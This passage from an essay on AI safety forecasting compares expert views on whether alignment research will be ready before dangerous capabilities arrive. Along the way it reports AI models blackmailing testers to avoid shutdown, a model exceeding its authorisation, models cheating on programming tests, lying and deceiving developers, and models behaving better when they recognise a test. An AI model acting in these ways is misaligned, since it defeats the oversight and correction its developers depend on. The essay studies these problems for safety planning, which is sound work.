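| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Hardly tried yet, and still the most worrying |

The long tasks worry him because money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any long-term goal, so training may reward a model for seeking them. A model with goals of its own would also have a reason to look aligned until its developers released it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in 2026 partly because it exceeded its authorisation, may be a mild example of this problem. But OpenAI caught it in testing, so it is still a case that people can detect.

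Hubinger places alignment on a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scale includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a mathematical question open since 1971. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. However, hard goals can be met on time. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked for a moon landing before the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969, so the error factor was about 0.95. Hubinger gives good reasons to expect a lot of work, but a goal is late only if planners underestimate the work or put in less effort than they planned.

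One reply to Yudkowsky is that people can't adopt their future views early unless they know which way those views will change. Some cynical veterans of AI were wrong. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation for nine years when he called high-quality machine translation impossible, and Ken Thompson's long experience with computer chess led him to predict that a computer would become champion fourteen years later than one did.

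A stronger reply is that researchers can arrange to fail safely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately misalign in a controlled setting, so they can test a fix and try again if it doesn't work. Hubinger wants to study the effects of long tasks this way before those effects appear in real products.

Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in 2022. He wrote that it would work only if researchers could foresee every serious problem, reproduce each one early, and find solutions that still hold in the more powerful system. He also guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers. Model organisms can reduce the number of unforeseen problems in the first dangerous system, but they can't show that none remain.

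### Expecting safety to come early

Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, expects AI to do much of the alignment research. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. A person who could not have invented a method may still be able to tell whether it works.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that a year earlier he had been nervous about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He wrote a memo about it inside Anthropic, which he now says "didn't age well". By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. This is a rare case of a safety researcher admitting to having been too pessimistic, but Anthropic has not published the memo, so outsiders cannot check how accurate it was.

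Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 models were much better aligned than its May models, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved again in November. Simple fixes had large effects. For example, most earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour, the rate fell to essentially zero and was still there when he wrote.

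Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but he would leave that job to an automated researcher that people trust, as his Superalignment team planned. People could read and understand its work because it would be about as capable as they are and working in their own field. He says Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts.

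In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they judged that trade correctly, the tools made a team roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11 and 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). At that pace, ten years of work would take between seven and a half and nine years. The tools have improved since then, but they would have to double a team's output from the start to halve the time.

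Leike acknowledges that current work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models produce. He also acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to do and hard to grade, and made little progress. Eight months after he wrote, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 turned out to be more deceptive than the version before it, so the trend has not been smooth since then.

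A reader's comment under his essay makes a more serious objection. Human science can be trusted partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time, independently, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. Three copies of the same model may all miss the same flaws, in which case the second and third reviews add almost nothing. The reader adds that even writing code and choosing what to plot involve many small judgements, so people can't separate out the doubtful decisions and check only those. Errors may also become more common as models move beyond what human writing could correct.

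Automation also speeds up capabilities research, where a rising score usually shows clearly that a change worked. If it speeds up both kinds of research equally, they still finish in the same order, but if it helps capabilities more, safety research could take half as long as expected and still finish second. Leike concedes that capabilities might improve so quickly that researchers have little time to learn how to align a superintelligence. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect safety research to speed up than to expect it to finish in time.

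### Using a different pattern for each problem

Hubinger and Leike disagree about the outlook, but they mostly agree on which problems are easy and which are hard. Both think researchers can fix misbehaviour that people can see and measure, and that nobody yet knows how to oversee work that people cannot understand. This suggests using a different reference class for each type of problem.

Removing a known fault or improving the result of an automated audit is like raising a benchmark score, because researchers or their agents can try hundreds of methods to improve a number. For problems of this type, the record of forecasts about competition mathematics, which were too pessimistic, is a reasonable guide.

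Knowing how a model will behave in untested situations is more like knowing whether a car can drive itself anywhere. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent does serious damage on fewer than one task in a million, developers need about three million tasks without serious damage. The formula is the same one that applies to crash-free miles. Driving is easier to test in one respect, because language models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test and cars do not. Developers can reduce this problem. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a dataset that was teaching Opus 4.5 to recognise tests, and that the model then recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less.

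This approach is difficult because problems can move from one group to the other. As models improve, people will lose the ability to check answers they can check today. Leike says the work would then feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Problems can move the other way when someone builds a good model organism or a new way of reading a network's internal activity.

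Having a benchmark also doesn't guarantee fast progress. Researchers have measured adversarial robustness for more than a decade, but *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's research, found that it was "not improving much". The practical gains came from separate models that screen a system's inputs and outputs.

Forecasters should still sort AI safety problems into types rather than apply one pattern to all of them. The sorting should depend on what people will be able to check when the dangerous system exists, which may be much less than they can check now. If a safe system needs solutions to both types of problem, it won't be ready until the slower type is solved.

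### Widening the range

A fourth response is to keep the central estimate but become less confident in it. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, so a new estimate might be too low or too high. The 2016 survey somewhat supports this, because researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks scored best when Levermore left their dates unchanged.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) shows how a wider range can improve a forecast. In 2022, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost the same median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024, 80.7% and 80%. Steinhardt gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%. A year later, the better-informed crowd on Metaculus put the chances of exceeding those scores at 7% and 15% respectively, so Steinhardt had the better range. He credits his practice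 at judging uncertainty, and he thinks most new forecasters make their ranges too narrow.

Forecasters who move their central estimate after every surprise may end up going back and forth. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, three *AI 2027* authors moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them reversed direction in early 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the 88% that forecasters had expected, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises against overreacting. Together, the models Epoch had run solved 87% of the problems, although no single model solved that many, so the miss may have been partly due to chance.

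If researchers expect to meet a deadline, widening the range of their forecast raises the estimated chance that they will miss it. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 10 years, and researchers expect to reach the safety goal in 5. If they are 90% sure that the goal will take between 2.5 and 10 years, they give it a 5% chance of taking longer than 10. If they widen the range to between 1.25 and 20 years and keep the central estimate at 5, that chance rises to about 21%. (This assumes a bell curve on a scale where every doubling is the same distance.)

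The main objection is that forecasts that were too short and forecasts that were too long do not cancel out if they concerned different kinds of goals. Forecasts about driving were mostly too short and those about Go mostly too long, so a wide range around the average describes neither well. A very wide range, such as McCarthy's "five to 500 years", also does little to help funders decide what to support. Widening the range makes sense for someone who knows only that an AI problem is unsolved, but someone who also knows that the solution has to withstand a clever attacker has a reason to move the centre of the range later as well.

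### Bensinger's inference

The worst combination would be for safety to come late and capabilities early, which none of these positions implies by itself. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2024 that this was already happening. He was responding to a report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before its rivals and solve the safety problems on the way. Bensinger objected that the plan needed several breakthroughs within a few years from a field that had not been especially productive. He added that safety and robustness had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, and capabilities faster.

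When someone asked which predictions Bensinger meant, another reader could trace only one, a forecast from the 2021 Hypermind contest about accuracy on images altered to fool the model. Bensinger confirmed that he had that contest in mind. AI did worse than forecast on this benchmark but not on the contest's other three, a contrast that Steinhardt called "somewhat worrying" in 2022. A footnote in a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar also cited the result, but described it as an "isolated, but illustrative" data point.

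The shortfall in robustness is weak evidence for a general pattern. If one of the four benchmarks had fallen short at random, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the safety-related one. The robustness result was also within the range that forecasters thought likely. The contest results don't establish whether robustness was harder than expected or had fewer people and less money devoted to it than language models did. Steinhardt's 2023 review scored only MATH and MMLU, so it did not test the pattern again.

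Later evidence on safety is mixed. The slow progress on robustness in 2025 supports Bensinger's view, and alignment can get worse from one version to the next, as it did with GPT-6.1. But the safety forecast in Leike's memo, if he describes it accurately, proved too pessimistic.

Capabilities have not always come early either. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and finds that most of those about capabilities are running behind. The scenario's predictions about safety and security risks have done better. The author's main example is Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. AI 2027 was an unusually fast scenario, so capabilities can lag behind it and still arrive sooner than most people expected. Bensinger's argument also depends more on when the first dangerous capability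 arrives than on the average pace of AI, and hacking ability has arrived sooner than many forecasters expected.

Bensinger may well be right about the direction. He also doubts Aschenbrenner's plan for reasons that do not depend on any forecast, such as the number of people in a large government project who would have to get difficult technical questions right.

### How the reference class decides the answer

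A second illustrative example shows how much depends on which past goals a planner chooses. Researchers again expect to reach the safety goal in 5 years, and the dangerous capability arrives in exactly 10. The planner thinks the safety goal will be like one of two past cases:

- With probability *w*, it is like Simon's chess forecast, with an error factor of 4. It takes 20 years and comes 10 years too late.
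- With probability 1 − *w*, it is like protein structure prediction after 2018, with a factor of 0.5. It takes 2.5 years and comes 7.5 years early.

The chance of solving the safety problem in time is therefore 1 − *w*. One way to choose *w* is to use the share of late goals among the ten compared earlier, or among those that seem most similar to it.

| Goals taken as a guide | Late goals | *w* | Chance that safety is in time |
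|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Those with automatic scoring | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Those that needed no reliability in uncontrolled conditions | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Those that needed at least some | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0% |

In this example, the same ten cases can support anything from 0% to 60%, depending on which ones the planner considers relevant. The percentages are only illustrative, because the ten goals are not a random sample and many of the late ones were late by a factor other than 4.

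The exact error factors matter much less. In this example, the safety goal is met in time as long as the factor is below 2. The only forecast from safety research that anyone can score, the one about attacked images, underestimated the time needed by a factor of about 1.7, which here would mean eight and a half years. A planner who relied on that forecast would conclude that safety research tends to run late but that there is still enough time.

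Averaging the two possibilities would also be misleading. If *w* is 0.6, the geometric mean of the error factors is about 1.7, which again gives an estimate of less than nine years for the safety goal, even though there is a 60% chance that it will take twenty.
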